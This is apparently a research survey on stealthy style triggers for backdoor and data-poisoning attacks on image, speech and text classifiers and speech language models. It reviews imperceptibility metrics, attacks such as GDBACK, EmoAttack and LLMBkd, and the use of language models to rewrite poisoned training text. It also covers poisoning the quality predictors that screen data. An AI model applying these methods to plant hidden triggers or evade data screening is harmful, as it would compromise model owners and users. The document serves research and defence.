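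SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] · [(2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)] · [(σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)].

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ is the contrast, σ₁₂ measures how much light and dark fall in the same places in both pictures, and each C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. Cutting a photograph's contrast by a fifth without changing its average brightness leaves the third factor near 1 and lowers the second only to about 0.98. Shifting the picture slightly lowers the score far more, because light and dark no longer line up.

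*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports an SSIM of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. A photograph of two actors scored 0.95 against a version with their faces swapped and 0.87 against a version with added noise.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through an object-recognition network and compares the network's responses, weighted to fit human judgements of similarity. It matches those judgements better than Lp distance does on ordinary distortions, but an attacker can exploit the network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used pairs of pictures that people and similarity measures ranked the same way by closeness to a reference. Changes too small for people to see often reversed the measures' ranking.

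FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections. It summarises a network's responses to each collection by their average μ and their spread Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ),

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. One bizarre picture among thousands barely moves it, so it can't clear or convict a single sample.

BRISQUE scores a single picture without comparing it to an original. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs vary in fairly regular ways, and BRISQUE uses departures from that pattern to predict how people would rate the picture's quality. Lower scores are better. BRISQUE detects blur and noise, but a sharp photograph with an odd purple cast may still score well.

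### Measures for text

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each of the N words after seeing the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The calculation needs no original, so it can't register a change of meaning. It also confuses rarity with bad writing. A stock verse from Genesis would probably score very well because the model has seen it many times, while a customer's own clumsy complaint might score badly.

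For embedding similarity, a network turns each of two sentences into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the lists. Sentences on the same subject tend to score high even when they contradict each other, as with "before Friday" and "not before Friday".

ParaScore evaluates paraphrases by adding a capped bonus for different wording to a similarity score of this sort. The bonus stops a system from scoring well by copying its input. In a restyling attack, however, different wording is part of what makes the trigger strong, so a stronger style can earn a higher score without being any less noticeable. Researchers can check all three measures by asking human annotators, as at least one study of text triggers has done.

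### What people notice

Sharif and colleagues argue that two images can be a small Lp distance apart and look different to a person, or a large distance apart and look the same, although Lp distance is supposed to indicate whether a person would see a difference. As an example of the second case, they cite slightly rotated and shifted 32×32-pixel pictures that look like their originals but have an L2 distance of at least 15.83 and an L∞ distance of at least 0.87 from them, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Their own experiments limited the L2 distance to 6 and the L∞ distance to 0.1.

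Three online studies with 399 people in all addressed the first point. Each participant saw either unaltered images, images altered to fool a model, or images altered by a similar distance to fool people as well. Participants chose the best of ten labels for each image. The L0 study used handwritten digits, and the other two used small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Distance from the original | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered to fool a model | Correct, altered to fool people too |
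|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing under 5% of a digit's pixels can leave it readable or turn it into a different digit. Sharif and colleagues add that the usual limits therefore allow visible attacks, but that this doesn't mean published attacks are visible.

Whether people notice an edit is a much finer measure than whether they misread a thumbnail. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested when people notice an edit. Participants increased a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat step by step until it looked just noticeably different. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

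Lp distances don't account for where in an image the changes are, but in one comparison, location affected how easily people noticed them. If s values each change by a, the distance is a · s^(1/p) for any p, wherever those values are. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 brightness levels when the values were scattered across the cat picture, but at 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes.

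Another result is more relevant to restyling. People noticed a fade across the whole panda picture, made by moving every colour value towards the middle of its range, at a median of 9.5 levels. They noticed the same fade in a central square at 6. At those points, the picture faded all over was nearly five times as far from the original by L2 distance as the one with the faded square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white animal made the edge of the square prominent, and a change of style often has no such edge.

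SSIM and distance inside a recognition network also failed to match people's judgements. L3, which is rarely used, fit best, but even its fit varied a good deal. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that Lp distances don't correlate with human judgement, and it provides a set of human ratings for testing replacement measures.

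Comparing an image with the original still makes sense for small added noise. If no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, nobody will see the change, whatever its pattern. Restyling changes nearly every pixel value by design, so the distance from the original is large whether the result looks natural or bad. That distance is closer to a measure of trigger strength than of damage, and it isn't comparable across styles.

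### Judging a sample without its original

Sen and colleagues let participants step back to the original at any time, and they note that a real inspector may not have it. The common measures sort as follows by what a checker would need:

| Needed besides the sample | Sound | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original | Signal-to-noise ratio, PESQ | Lp, SSIM, LPIPS | Embedding similarity, ParaScore |
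| Another clip of the speaker | Speaker match | | |
| The correct words | Word error rate | | |
| Collections to compare | | FID | |
| Nothing | NISQA, mean opinion score | BRISQUE | Perplexity |

An inspector of training data has the sample, its label and the rest of the dataset. Word error rate can be computed using just the sample and its label, but it passes a correctly labelled clip in any style that leaves the word clear, as does an annotator's check of the words. For a restyled "yes", the useful test is whether the clip is unusual among the dataset's other clips of "yes", which no score for the clip alone can show.

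Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used several of these measures in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They computed SSIM between each poisoned image and its clean version, FID between the poisoned images and clean images of the target class, and BRISQUE for each image alone. They also used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to score quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. Poisoned and clean images usually had similar scores, and they conclude that most of the attacks are stealthy. One exception was LF, which did badly on FID. It limits its trigger to smooth, low-frequency patterns but doesn't limit the trigger's size. Another was Input-Aware, in which a network generates a trigger for each image with no special limit on how visible it is.

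The conclusion is stronger than the scores support, because nobody asked people to look at the images. A 3×3 white square in the corner of a 32×32 picture is easy to see, but a 7×7 SSIM window overlaps it at only 9 of 676 positions. If the score at those nine fell to zero and the rest stayed at 1, the average would still be about 0.99. The FID comparison is also flawed, because the poisoned images in a dirty-label attack show objects from other classes. Their FID against the target class would be well above zero even if the trigger did not change the images.

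### Three questions to ask people

Human tests avoid some of these faults, but their results depend on what people are asked. Researchers measure intelligibility by asking people to identify what is said or shown in a sample, quality by asking them to rate it, and noticeability by asking them which sample is odd. A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

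Sharif and colleagues asked people what each image showed, and they acknowledge that whether an attack is conspicuous is a separate question. Their attack on digits changed about 38 of 784 pixels on average, and people still read 97% of the digits correctly. Some of the digits may well have looked speckled, but the researchers didn't ask people about that.

In *Fake the Real*, ten listeners each heard ten clean clips and their converted versions, and judged whether each pair had the same content and whether either clip sounded abnormal. Nobody reported a difference in content or an abnormal clip. The listeners weren't asked whether the same person was speaking, and they would probably have said no. The test also included no obviously faulty clips, as far as the paper reports, so the result could mean that the fakes were convincing or that listeners answered "normal" to everything. In a separate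 study, Sen and colleagues excluded 26 of their 68 participants for inattention.

The attack invisibility rate, which is the share of poisoned samples that inspectors fail to flag, has the same weakness. An inspector who flags nothing gives the attack a rate of 100%, and one who flags 30% of samples at random gives it about 70%. The rate means little without the share of clean samples that the same inspectors flagged.

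When researchers do ask people to compare real and altered pictures, the changes tend to be more noticeable than claimed. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected human ratings for six attacks that either recolour a picture or alter it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible, but ratings of real and modified images clearly differed even for the most promising of the six. The simplest recolouring attack did better than four of the other five, so a more elaborate method doesn't guarantee a less noticeable result.

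### When the scoring model is poisoned

A learned quality predictor is a trained model too, so an attacker can poison its training data. In *EventTrojan*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2023) poisoned two speech-quality predictors, NISQA and SSL-MOS, by altering 3% of the training clips and giving them the top rating of 5.

In one version the trigger was a short dropout in the middle of speech, like those a bad connection causes in an online meeting, and in the other it was conversion into the voice of one of several publicly known speakers. Both can occur without the attacker present. The poisoned predictors scored at least 97% of triggered clips within half a point of 5. On clean clips, their correlation with human ratings fell by 0.01 at most, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the poisoning. Setting the target score to 1 worked about as well, so an attacker could also make triggered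 clips score badly.

The voice-conversion version is the worrying one for anyone who screens speech with such a predictor, because the predictor would give its highest scores to the restyled clips it should flag. The attacker would need access to the predictor's training data as well as the dataset being screened, which makes the attack considerably harder.

Even before any poisoning, the predictors in these experiments agreed least with listeners on artificial speech, which includes the output of neural voice converters. Their scores had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 with human ratings on one set of meeting recordings, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on converted speech and 0.49 to 0.64 on synthesised speech. Part of the drop may come from differences between the datasets, such as a narrower range of quality.

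## Style triggers in speech

JingleBack, the guitar-effect attack of Koffas and colleagues, is a useful first test of the trade-off because they measured both how well the triggers worked and how many words people could still make out. They used 30 words from Warden's collection, with "yes" as the attacker's label. The attack targeted a large and a small convolutional network (a type that scans for local patterns) and an LSTM, which processes a clip slice by slice. The researchers trained four models for each combination of six styles, dirty or clean labels, three poisoning rates of up to 1% and three networks, for a total of 432 poisoned models.

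The attacker doesn't need to poison many clips. The 30-word version of the collection has 64,727 clips, and 64% of them went into training, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 40 clips and 1% means about 400. The best attack succeeded on 96% of triggered clips. Poisoning lowered the models' F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, by an average of 0.24 points. The score fell by more than 2 points in only 23 of the 432 models, so an accuracy test would seldom have exposed the attack.

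In the listening test, 30 people identified the words in 250 clips, with three people hearing each clip. Koffas and colleagues plotted the success rates but discussed only some of them in the text, so the last two columns below cover only the results they discussed.

| Style | Effects, in order | Words recognised | Success, dirty labels | Success, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95% | | |
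| 0 | Pitch up ten semitones | 71% | Not singled out | Ineffective, but ahead of style 4 |
| 1 | Distortion | 80% | Below style 3 | Ineffective |
| 2 | Chorus | 89% | Over 50% at 0.1% poisoning (large CNN) | Ineffective |
| 3 | Pitch shift, distortion, chorus | 45% | Over 50% at 0.1% poisoning (large CNN) | Effective |
| 4 | Chorus, distortion, reverberation | 86% | Not singled out | Ineffective |
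| 5 | Gain, high-pass filter, phaser | 86% | Over 50% at 0.1% poisoning (both CNNs) | Effective |

If the 750 judgements were spread evenly over the seven conditions, each percentage is based on about 107 and could easily be off by six or seven points. The listeners may therefore have found styles 2, 4 and 5 equally clear. Style 3 was much worse. Koffas and colleagues call the loss of quality slight, which is hard to accept for a style that left people unable to identify more than half the words.

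### More distortion, more success

Koffas and colleagues found that strengthening the effect within a single style made the attack more successful, most visibly with clean labels. They raised the chorus amplitude of style 2 from 2 to 10 and the gain of style 5 from 4 to 20 decibels. They didn't play the stronger versions to listeners, so the results don't show whether audio quality fell as success rose. They left the balance between the two to future work.

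The speech may not have become much harder to understand. Gain mainly makes a clip louder, which obscures the words only if a later processing step flattens the peaks. Under the paper's formula for chorus, raising the amplitude from 2 to 10 makes some frequencies up to 11 times their original strength, but the difference between the most and least amplified frequencies shrinks from about 9.5 to 1.7 decibels. So the models may have learned loudness as much as chorus. If so, a defender could weaken the trigger by setting every clip to the same volume before training.

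The simple trade-off between clarity and attack success doesn't hold across styles. Listeners recognised 86% of words in both style 4 and style 5, but only style 5 worked with clean labels. Style 1 was no clearer than style 5 and did worse. Koffas and colleagues think success depends on how far an effect moves a clip in the features the model receives, which here were a compact description of the spectrum in each short slice of sound. An effect can move those features a long way while leaving the word recognisable, and adding more effects doesn't necessarily move them further.

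Intelligibility still matters to a clean-label attacker, because the poisoned clips have to survive a label check. Suppose the attacker submits 400 restyled clips of "yes" and one annotator types the word heard in each. If annotators do as well as the study's listeners, about 344 clips would pass in style 5, compared with 180 in style 3. An ordinary quality check would therefore remove more than half of the style 3 poison.

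The annotator might also notice the effect. Koffas and colleagues asked listeners only to identify words, not to judge whether a clip sounded altered. A one-second "yes" with a phaser effect probably sounds odd to most people even when the word is clear, so the 86% for style 5 isn't evidence that the trigger would go unnoticed.

### Clips that models mishear and people don't

The same clips also caused errors in unpoisoned models. On average, these models misclassified about 70% of the clips in styles 0 and 3. For style 5, the error rate was 43% for the large convolutional network, 70% for the small one and 51% for the LSTM, while people misidentified only 14% of the clips. An attacker wants a style like this, which impairs models much more than human listeners.

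These errors make the success rates slightly harder to interpret. A backdoor succeeds only if the model answers "yes". If a 70% error rate were spread evenly over the 29 wrong words, about 2.4% of clips would be labeled "yes" by chance, but errors on distorted speech may well cluster on a few words. The share of restyled clips that a clean model labels "yes" would be a better baseline than zero, but the paper doesn't report it.

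Styles 3 and 5 were difficult for unpoisoned models, much like the images that Turner and colleagues degraded to make a model rely on the trigger. This difficulty may also help to explain the clean-label results. Style 0 doesn't fit this explanation, because models misrecognized it about as often as style 3, yet it was a poor clean-label trigger.

Styles 2 and 5 also worked on speaker identification, where a model decides which of a fixed set of people is talking. With dirty labels and 1% poisoning, style 2 succeeded on 90% of clips and style 5 on 99.5% in an easy test with five speakers. In a harder test with 24 speakers, the rates were 41% and 77%. The harder test had only 240 recordings, so unless Koffas and colleagues cut each recording into several clips, 1% of the training data would be one or two clips. I'd want to see the 24-speaker result repeated before relying on it.

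### Changing one part of speech

Guitar effects change several properties of a clip at once, and they sound artificial. Later attacks try to alter only one component of speech, such as timbre, pitch or rhythm, so that the change might pass for ordinary variation between speakers. A dataset with thousands of speakers already contains high and low voices and fast and slow talkers.

Cai and colleagues proposed two such attacks. PBSM (pitch boosting and sound masking), described earlier, raises the pitch and adds a hidden sound but keeps the words and their pace. Software that tracks pitch could detect the shift. VSVC (voiceprint selection and voice conversion) keeps the words and rhythm but replaces the speaker's timbre with someone else's. A speaker-matching network could detect that change if given another clip of the speaker. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks sometimes weaken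 with clean labels or when a loudspeaker plays the clips.

Emotion is a less distinct component of style, because anger or sadness changes pitch, loudness and pace together. *EmoAttack* (Yao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used a neural converter to change the emotion of a clip while trying to keep the words and the speaker's identity. With 50 or 60 poisoned clips, the attack reached a success rate of over 99.9% on spoken commands, and the paper reports that PBSM and VSVC needed 250 to 350. Angry and happy speech needed the fewest clips to reach full success, so the attacker can set the trigger strength by choosing the emotion.

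An emotion recogniser could detect this trigger. Yao and colleagues checked their conversions with one, which scored about 0.74 out of 1 at identifying the intended emotion. They present this as a sign that the conversion works, but a defender with similar software could probably find a suspicious group of angry clips under one label.

Ten people each compared 30 poisoned clips with the originals and scored them from 0 to 5 on whether the content matched and the clips sounded normal. Clean speech averaged 4.12, emotion conversion 3.98, VSVC 3.94 and PBSM 3.72. The 0.04 gap between emotion conversion and VSVC means little, because the score combines intelligibility with naturalness and the paper gives no margins of error. Yao and colleagues also didn't report ratings by emotion, which would have shown whether the most effective emotions sounded worst.

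Another reason for caution about their comparison with older attacks is that the figures for two attacks that add noise are identical to those in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* for all four command recognisers. The papers share several authors but describe different versions of the dataset, different training lengths and, in one case, a different network, so at least one set of figures probably doesn't come from the experiment it accompanies.

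### Rhythm

The trigger in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, called RSRT (random spectrogram rhythm transformation), stretches or squeezes a word and aims to keep its content, pitch and timbre. The paper argues that a change of rhythm is hard to detect because the length of a syllable is hard to measure. It compares the trigger with others on 500 clips:

| Trigger | PESQ | Speaker match | Word error rate |
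|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 | 99.2% | 0.00% |
| Fixed pattern in the spectrogram | 2.06 | 92.8% | 1.46% |
| Short noise clip | 1.23 | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Background noise | 1.04 | 56.7% | 23.1% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 1.54 | 86.7% | 10.5% |
| Raised pitch (PBSM) | 1.96 | 93.6% | 2.67% |
| Converted voice (VSVC) | 2.15 | 0.94% | 1.24% |
| Stretched rhythm | 2.37 | 98.7% | 1.05% |
| Squeezed rhythm | 2.25 | 97.6% | 1.25% |

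The broad pattern is believable. Added noise damages the words, voice conversion changes little besides the speaker, and a change of rhythm has little effect on either check. The PESQ column is much weaker evidence because the score for clean speech is implausibly low. Words stretched to twice their length also score almost as well as clean speech, when they should score badly against their originals because PESQ corrects for delays but not for a change of pace.

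The ultrasonic row is also odd. Clips limited to 8,000 Hz can't contain ultrasound, and an inaudible tone shouldn't cause errors in a tenth of the words, so the paper probably tested an audible sound.

A separate experiment varied the amount of stretching and the number of poisoned clips:

| Length of the word | 50 clips | 100 clips | 150 clips | 200 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10.7% | 65.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% |
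| 1.5 times | 86.7% | 91.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 2 times | 78.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% | 100% |

An attacker can make up for a weak trigger with more poisoned clips. Stretching words by a fifth took 200 clips to match what stretching them by half did with 50. Doubling the length brought no clear gain over 1.5 times, and did worse with 50 or 100 clips, so success doesn't always rise with strength. The quality scores cover only the strongest settings, doubling or halving the length, so the paper doesn't show how much quality milder settings would preserve.

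### When the model learns the tool

A model can learn any feature that the poisoned clips share, including damage from the tool that made them, rather than the feature the attacker intended. Ye and colleagues found evidence of this in their voice-conversion attack, which succeeded on over 99% of clips in four models at a 1% poisoning rate. When they fed one of the models genuine recordings of the people whose voices they had imitated, the backdoor never activated. Converting a clip with a different recording of the same person activated it 92% to 99.75% of the time, while converting the clip into another person's voice did so at most 12% of the time.

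The model had apparently learned some combination of the imitated voice and the converter's own traces. This helps the attacker, because a real person with that voice won't set off the backdoor by accident. It also lets a defender look for the converter's traces, regardless of who is speaking. The rebuilding damage described earlier normally hurts the attacker, but here it is part of the trigger.

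The rhythm attack has a similar weakness. It passes all its poisoned clips through a vocoder and then pads them with pure silence, whereas a volunteer's recording has room noise before and after the word. A model could learn to detect the vocoding or the silence without learning rhythm. The clips stretched by only a fifth provide a partial check, since they went through the same steps and 50 of them produced a success rate of 10.7%. Vocoding and padding alone were evidently not enough with 50 clips, but they may have contributed to the higher success rates. Testing clips with vocoding and padding but no change of rhythm would show whether they did.

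*EmoBack* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by using real recordings of actors speaking in a given emotion. The attackers changed only the speaker labels, replacing them with the target's. Their best attack on speaker identification succeeded in 98.9% of cases, and clean accuracy stayed at or above 86.4% across the tests. Because the sound was unedited, listeners had no loss of quality to notice, but checking who was speaking could still have exposed the false labels.

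Neutral speech was among their most effective triggers, which seems to contradict the rule that a style has to be rare. It worked because they relabelled every clip in the chosen emotion and deleted some of them to reach poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, which left no correctly labelled clips in that emotion to counteract the backdoor. An attacker who can only contribute clips couldn't do this. Once deployed, a backdoor triggered by neutral speech would also make the model misidentify nearly everyone who speaks normally.

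### Delays that a spectrogram hides

A more recent attack changes neither the loudness of any frequency nor the speaker's pitch, timbre or pace. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, delay some frequencies slightly more than others. They use an all-pass filter, which lets every frequency through at its original strength but changes its phase. If φₓ is the phase of the original at frequency ω and φ_A is the shift from one pass, K passes give

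φ_y(ω) = φₓ(ω) + K φ_A(ω),

and the delay at each frequency is

τ(ω) = −K · dφ_A/dω.

K directly controls the trigger strength. With the ten passes used in the paper, the calculated delay is about 12 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz but less than 1 millisecond at 3,000 Hz.

With dirty labels and 5% poisoning, the attack on speaker identification succeeded 94.7% to 99.7% of the time across two datasets and three models. A model trained on a ten-pass trigger responded to only 0.6% of triggers with two passes, 16.6% with four and 67.9% with six, but to more than 99% with twelve or fourteen. Moving the delay by 500 Hz in either direction cut the success rate to 1.5% or less.

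Xiong and colleagues also tested what the model had learned, which the rhythm paper didn't do. The backdoor fired on 99.8% of clips when they kept only the altered phase, but on just 0.3% when they kept only the altered loudness pattern, about as often as on clean speech. Reversing the delay reduced the rate to 0.1%.

They ran six other attacks on the same data, which allows a fairer test of the trade-off than comparing figures between papers. The success rates below are averages over the six combinations of dataset and model. UTMOS is a network that predicts listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

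| Trigger | Average success | UTMOS | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| Raised pitch (PBSM) | 99.9% | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| Slower speech | 97.9% | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Frequency-dependent delay (GDBACK) | 97.0% | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Fixed phase values | 90.6% | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| Varying loudness | 83.6% | 3.64 | 3.97 |
| Phase copied from other speech | 76.1% | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Padding | 65.3% | 3.99 | 4.04 |

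If GDBACK is excluded, triggers that damage speech more, as measured by UTMOS, generally succeed more often, with only two neighbouring attacks out of order. GDBACK scores close to clean speech but still succeeds 97% of the time. However, GDBACK's designers chose the settings for all seven attacks, and a milder version of PBSM might have kept most of its success with much less damage.

Estimates of PBSM's quality differ widely. Its predicted rating of 1.29 would mean very poor speech, but the ten listeners in the emotion study rated it 3.72, only 0.4 below clean speech. Different settings or the predictors' trouble with artificial sounds could explain the gap. One paper's quality figure for an attack therefore shouldn't be generalized to every use of that attack.

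GDBACK has no human listening test. Besides predicting ratings with NISQA, Xiong and colleagues had a speech recogniser transcribe 1,000 clips. Its word error rate rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%, which is good evidence that the words stay intelligible. The evidence on naturalness is weaker, because NISQA works from a spectrogram that leaves out phase and so could hardly have detected the change. People can sometimes hear one band of frequencies lag by a few milliseconds in a sharp click, and might also hear it in a "t", which sounds rather like a click.

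A spectrogram won't help a human inspector much either. Xiong and colleagues suggest that defenders look for unusual delays between frequencies. When the audio was played by a phone and recorded from a metre away, the attack still worked in 96.5% and 99% of cases for two models, but in only 78% for the third. Xiong and colleagues leave clean-label versions to future work.

### A voice that needs no editing

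The trigger in Krčo and colleagues' speaker-activated backdoor is a person's own unedited voice, so sample quality is not a concern when the backdoor is used. They trained speech recognisers to replace whatever that person said with a fixed phrase. Training on two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech gave a success rate of 90.2% with Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech recogniser, compared with 72.6% for the real recordings alone. They tested only on genuine recordings, so unlike the voice-conversion backdoor, this one responds to the real person.

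The damage appears in the model instead of the clip. On one test collection not used in training, Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. An owner who compared the model with the original would probably notice. The error rate of Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser rose by at most 1.6 points on any of three collections, so such a large increase isn't inevitable.

Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper-medium on a harder backdoor task, adding or removing a "not" when the chosen person spoke, which reverses the meaning but leaves a fluent transcript. The model did this correctly in 35% of suitable clips, and its error rate on the same test collection rose more than it had with the easier task, to 19.7%.

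When the trigger is a natural voice, the attacker can't make it more distinctive. With Whisper-medium, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time for the main target but only 50% to 68% for four others. Similar voices can also cause false activations. For one target, 10.9% of clips from the 16 closest voices set off the backdoor. For the main target, the larger Whisper model raised the success rate to 99.5% but also raised false activations among the closest voices from 2.8% to 7.2%.

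Ordinary recording conditions can also weaken the attack. Limiting the audio to the frequency range of a telephone line cut average attack success from 90.2% to 53.2%, though results varied widely between training runs. Retraining Whisper-medium on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor, even without recordings of the target.

Style triggers could be more useful in speech language models, which take audio as input and answer in text. A transcript discards the speaker's voice, pace and background noise, but all three can affect these models' answers. Krčo and colleagues describe two studies of acoustic triggers. Lin and colleagues used added noise and altered speaking rate as triggers in speech language models, and Fortier and colleagues studied how such triggers pass through a model's components. In both studies, the attacker still has to alter the sound when the model is used.

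The paper's own voice trigger worked in two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech language model from Alibaba, with success rates of 77.4% and 92.4%. It was much less selective there. On one collection of ordinary speech, the two versions produced the attacker's phrase for 26% and 19% of clips, while Whisper-medium and Parakeet never did. Retraining on clean data also removed the backdoor less reliably. For one of two target speakers, the smaller version kept most of its backdoor after retraining on one collection and lost it completely only when the new data included that speaker's voice.

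## Style triggers in text

The first style triggers for text were whole registers, the kinds of language that go with a genre or setting, such as biblical English. Qi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with StyleBkd, and Pan and colleagues followed in 2022 with LISM. Both attacks used a paraphrase model to rewrite ordinary sentences in the trigger register. According to *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024), StyleBkd is based on the idea that many language tasks don't depend on style. For example, a classifier doesn't need register to sort film reviews into positive and negative, so it can learn to label biblical English as positive without getting worse at ordinary reviews.

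StyleBkd's weak point was its paraphrase model, STRAP. You, Hammoudeh and Lowd explain in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) that STRAP had to be trained on a collection of texts in the chosen style. Qi and colleagues tested five styles: biblical English, Shakespeare, poetry, lyrics and tweets. STRAP sometimes changed a text's meaning and sometimes failed to add the style. For example, one film review reads "routine, harmless diversion and little else". In biblical style, STRAP changed "little else" to "little ones", which loses the criticism. In tweet style, it returned the sentence unchanged, so the sample meant to be poisoned contained no trigger.

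### What language models changed

Wencong You and colleagues replaced STRAP with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and called the resulting attack LLMBkd. The attacker no longer needs to collect texts or train a paraphraser, and can ask for almost any style. The researchers tried 14 styles, including those of lawyers, sports commentators and Gen-Z speakers.

Their main test used SST-2, a standard dataset of short excerpts from film reviews. The poisoned texts had correct labels, and the attacker's target label was "positive". At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 69 poisoned texts alongside 6,920 clean ones, attacks using biblical style succeeded 92.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts and 19.1% when STRAP did. For tweet style, the rates were 26.1% and 11.7%. Short, punchy film reviews already resemble tweets, so the weaker result fits the rule that a trigger style has to be rare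 in the clean data.

Better paraphrasing may not explain the whole gain, because GPT-3.5 also set the sentiment. It made the poisoned training reviews mildly positive and the test reviews negative, whatever the originals said. Mild praise is a weaker signal of the positive label than strong praise, so a classifier is more likely to learn the style. Turner and colleagues got a similar effect by degrading their images. Reversing a reviewer's opinion also isn't strictly restyling, because it changes what the review says. For news topics, You and colleagues rewrote only texts that already belonged to the target class.

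An attacker who knows what type of model the victim uses can also select the poison by training a clean model of the same type and keeping the rewrites it is least likely to give the target label. On film reviews, still at 1% poisoning, selection raised StyleBkd's success from 19.1% to 45.0%. It raised the success of Addsent, an older attack that inserts the phrase "I watch this 3D movie" at a random point, from 19.2% to 86.1%. LLMBkd had less room to improve and went from 92.0% to 96.7%.

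Even a rewrite in no particular style can act as a trigger. With selection, plain paraphrases by GPT-3.5 succeeded in 39.7% of cases on film reviews, 85.4% on social-media posts labelled for abuse, and 96.1% on news. The classifier had presumably learned to recognise GPT-3.5's prose, much as the speech model in *Fake the Real* learned its voice converter's traces. Formatting may have helped on the news texts, which had capitalised headers that language-model rewrites lacked. Two of the same researchers removed these headers in a later paper for that reason.

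You et al. checked whether people agreed with the labels. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk barely beat chance even on the original reviews, so You et al. hired five computer science graduate students, who each labelled 600 texts. The students agreed with the labels more often for LLMBkd's texts than for texts from the other paraphrasing attacks, and more often for tweet-style texts than for texts in biblical English. They judged only sentiment, not whether the texts sounded odd.

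You and colleagues relied on automatic measures of naturalness. Biblical rewrites by GPT-3.5 lowered the average perplexity of the film reviews by 224, compared with 119 for StyleBkd. GPT-3.5's rewrites of the social-media posts lowered it by 2,871, mostly because the original posts were so messy. A grammatical, well-punctuated sentence might stand out among them, as You and colleagues note in their limitations. They also suggest that attackers could look for a "sweet spot", a style distinct enough to learn but hard to notice.

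### One trait instead of a whole register

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) looks for that balance by separating registers into individual traits. Biblical English, for example, combines archaic words, a formal tone, unusual word order and repetition. The paper's attack, AttrBkd, uses one such trait as its trigger. In the main experiments, You and Lowd had a language model describe the style of texts from an older attack, then chose a trait that came up often.

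They did this for five attacks. Biblical style gave old-fashioned diction, tweet style gave informal language and internet slang, and plain paraphrasing gave a conversational tone. SynBkd, which forces every text into the same grammatical structure, gave short, choppy sentences. Addsent gave an emphasis on the film's 3D visuals, which is a subject rather than a style.

You and Lowd then tested all ten attacks, the five originals and the five derived from them, on the film reviews at 5% poisoning, with selection throughout. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, did the rewriting for the single traits and for the biblical, tweet and plain versions. Seven students, all native English speakers with no other role in the project, completed three tasks in order:

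1. They labelled 220 texts as positive, negative or unclear. These were 20 texts from each attack and 20 clean reviews.
2. They compared 20 clean reviews with their ten altered versions and rated each version from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning and for similarity of grammar and style.
3. They looked at pages of 20 texts, each with ten clean reviews and one poisoned text from every attack, and picked out the texts that stood out.

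In the third task, seven annotators each judged 20 poisoned texts per attack, giving 140 judgements per attack. The attack invisibility rates below are based on these judgements.

| Original attack | Success, original | Invisibility, original | Trait taken from it | Success, trait | Invisibility, trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase (Addsent) | 95.7% | 22.1% | Emphasis on 3D visuals | 72.0% | 72.1% |
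| Fixed grammar (SynBkd) | 80.6% | 37.9% | Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 64.3% |
| Biblical style (LLMBkd) | 99.6% | 36.4% | Old-fashioned diction | 99.7% | 45.0% |
| Tweet style (LLMBkd) | 95.9% | 54.3% | Informal language and slang | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Plain paraphrase (LLMBkd) | 10.9% | 93.6% | Conversational tone | 83.3% | 76.4% |

In three of the five pairs, the single trait succeeded more often and was harder to spot, although the biblical pair's success rates are practically equal. The other two pairs show the usual trade-off between success and stealth. The trait derived from Addsent was much harder to spot than the inserted phrase but succeeded less often. A conversational tone turned plain paraphrasing into a working attack, but annotators noticed it more.

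Some of the gains in invisibility are small. Annotators missed the old-fashioned diction 63 times out of 140 and the full biblical style 51 times. They missed slang 90 times and tweets 76 times. These differences could be due to chance, especially because all seven annotators judged the same 20 texts. The large gains came against Addsent and SynBkd, which often produce broken English, so they are easy to improve on.

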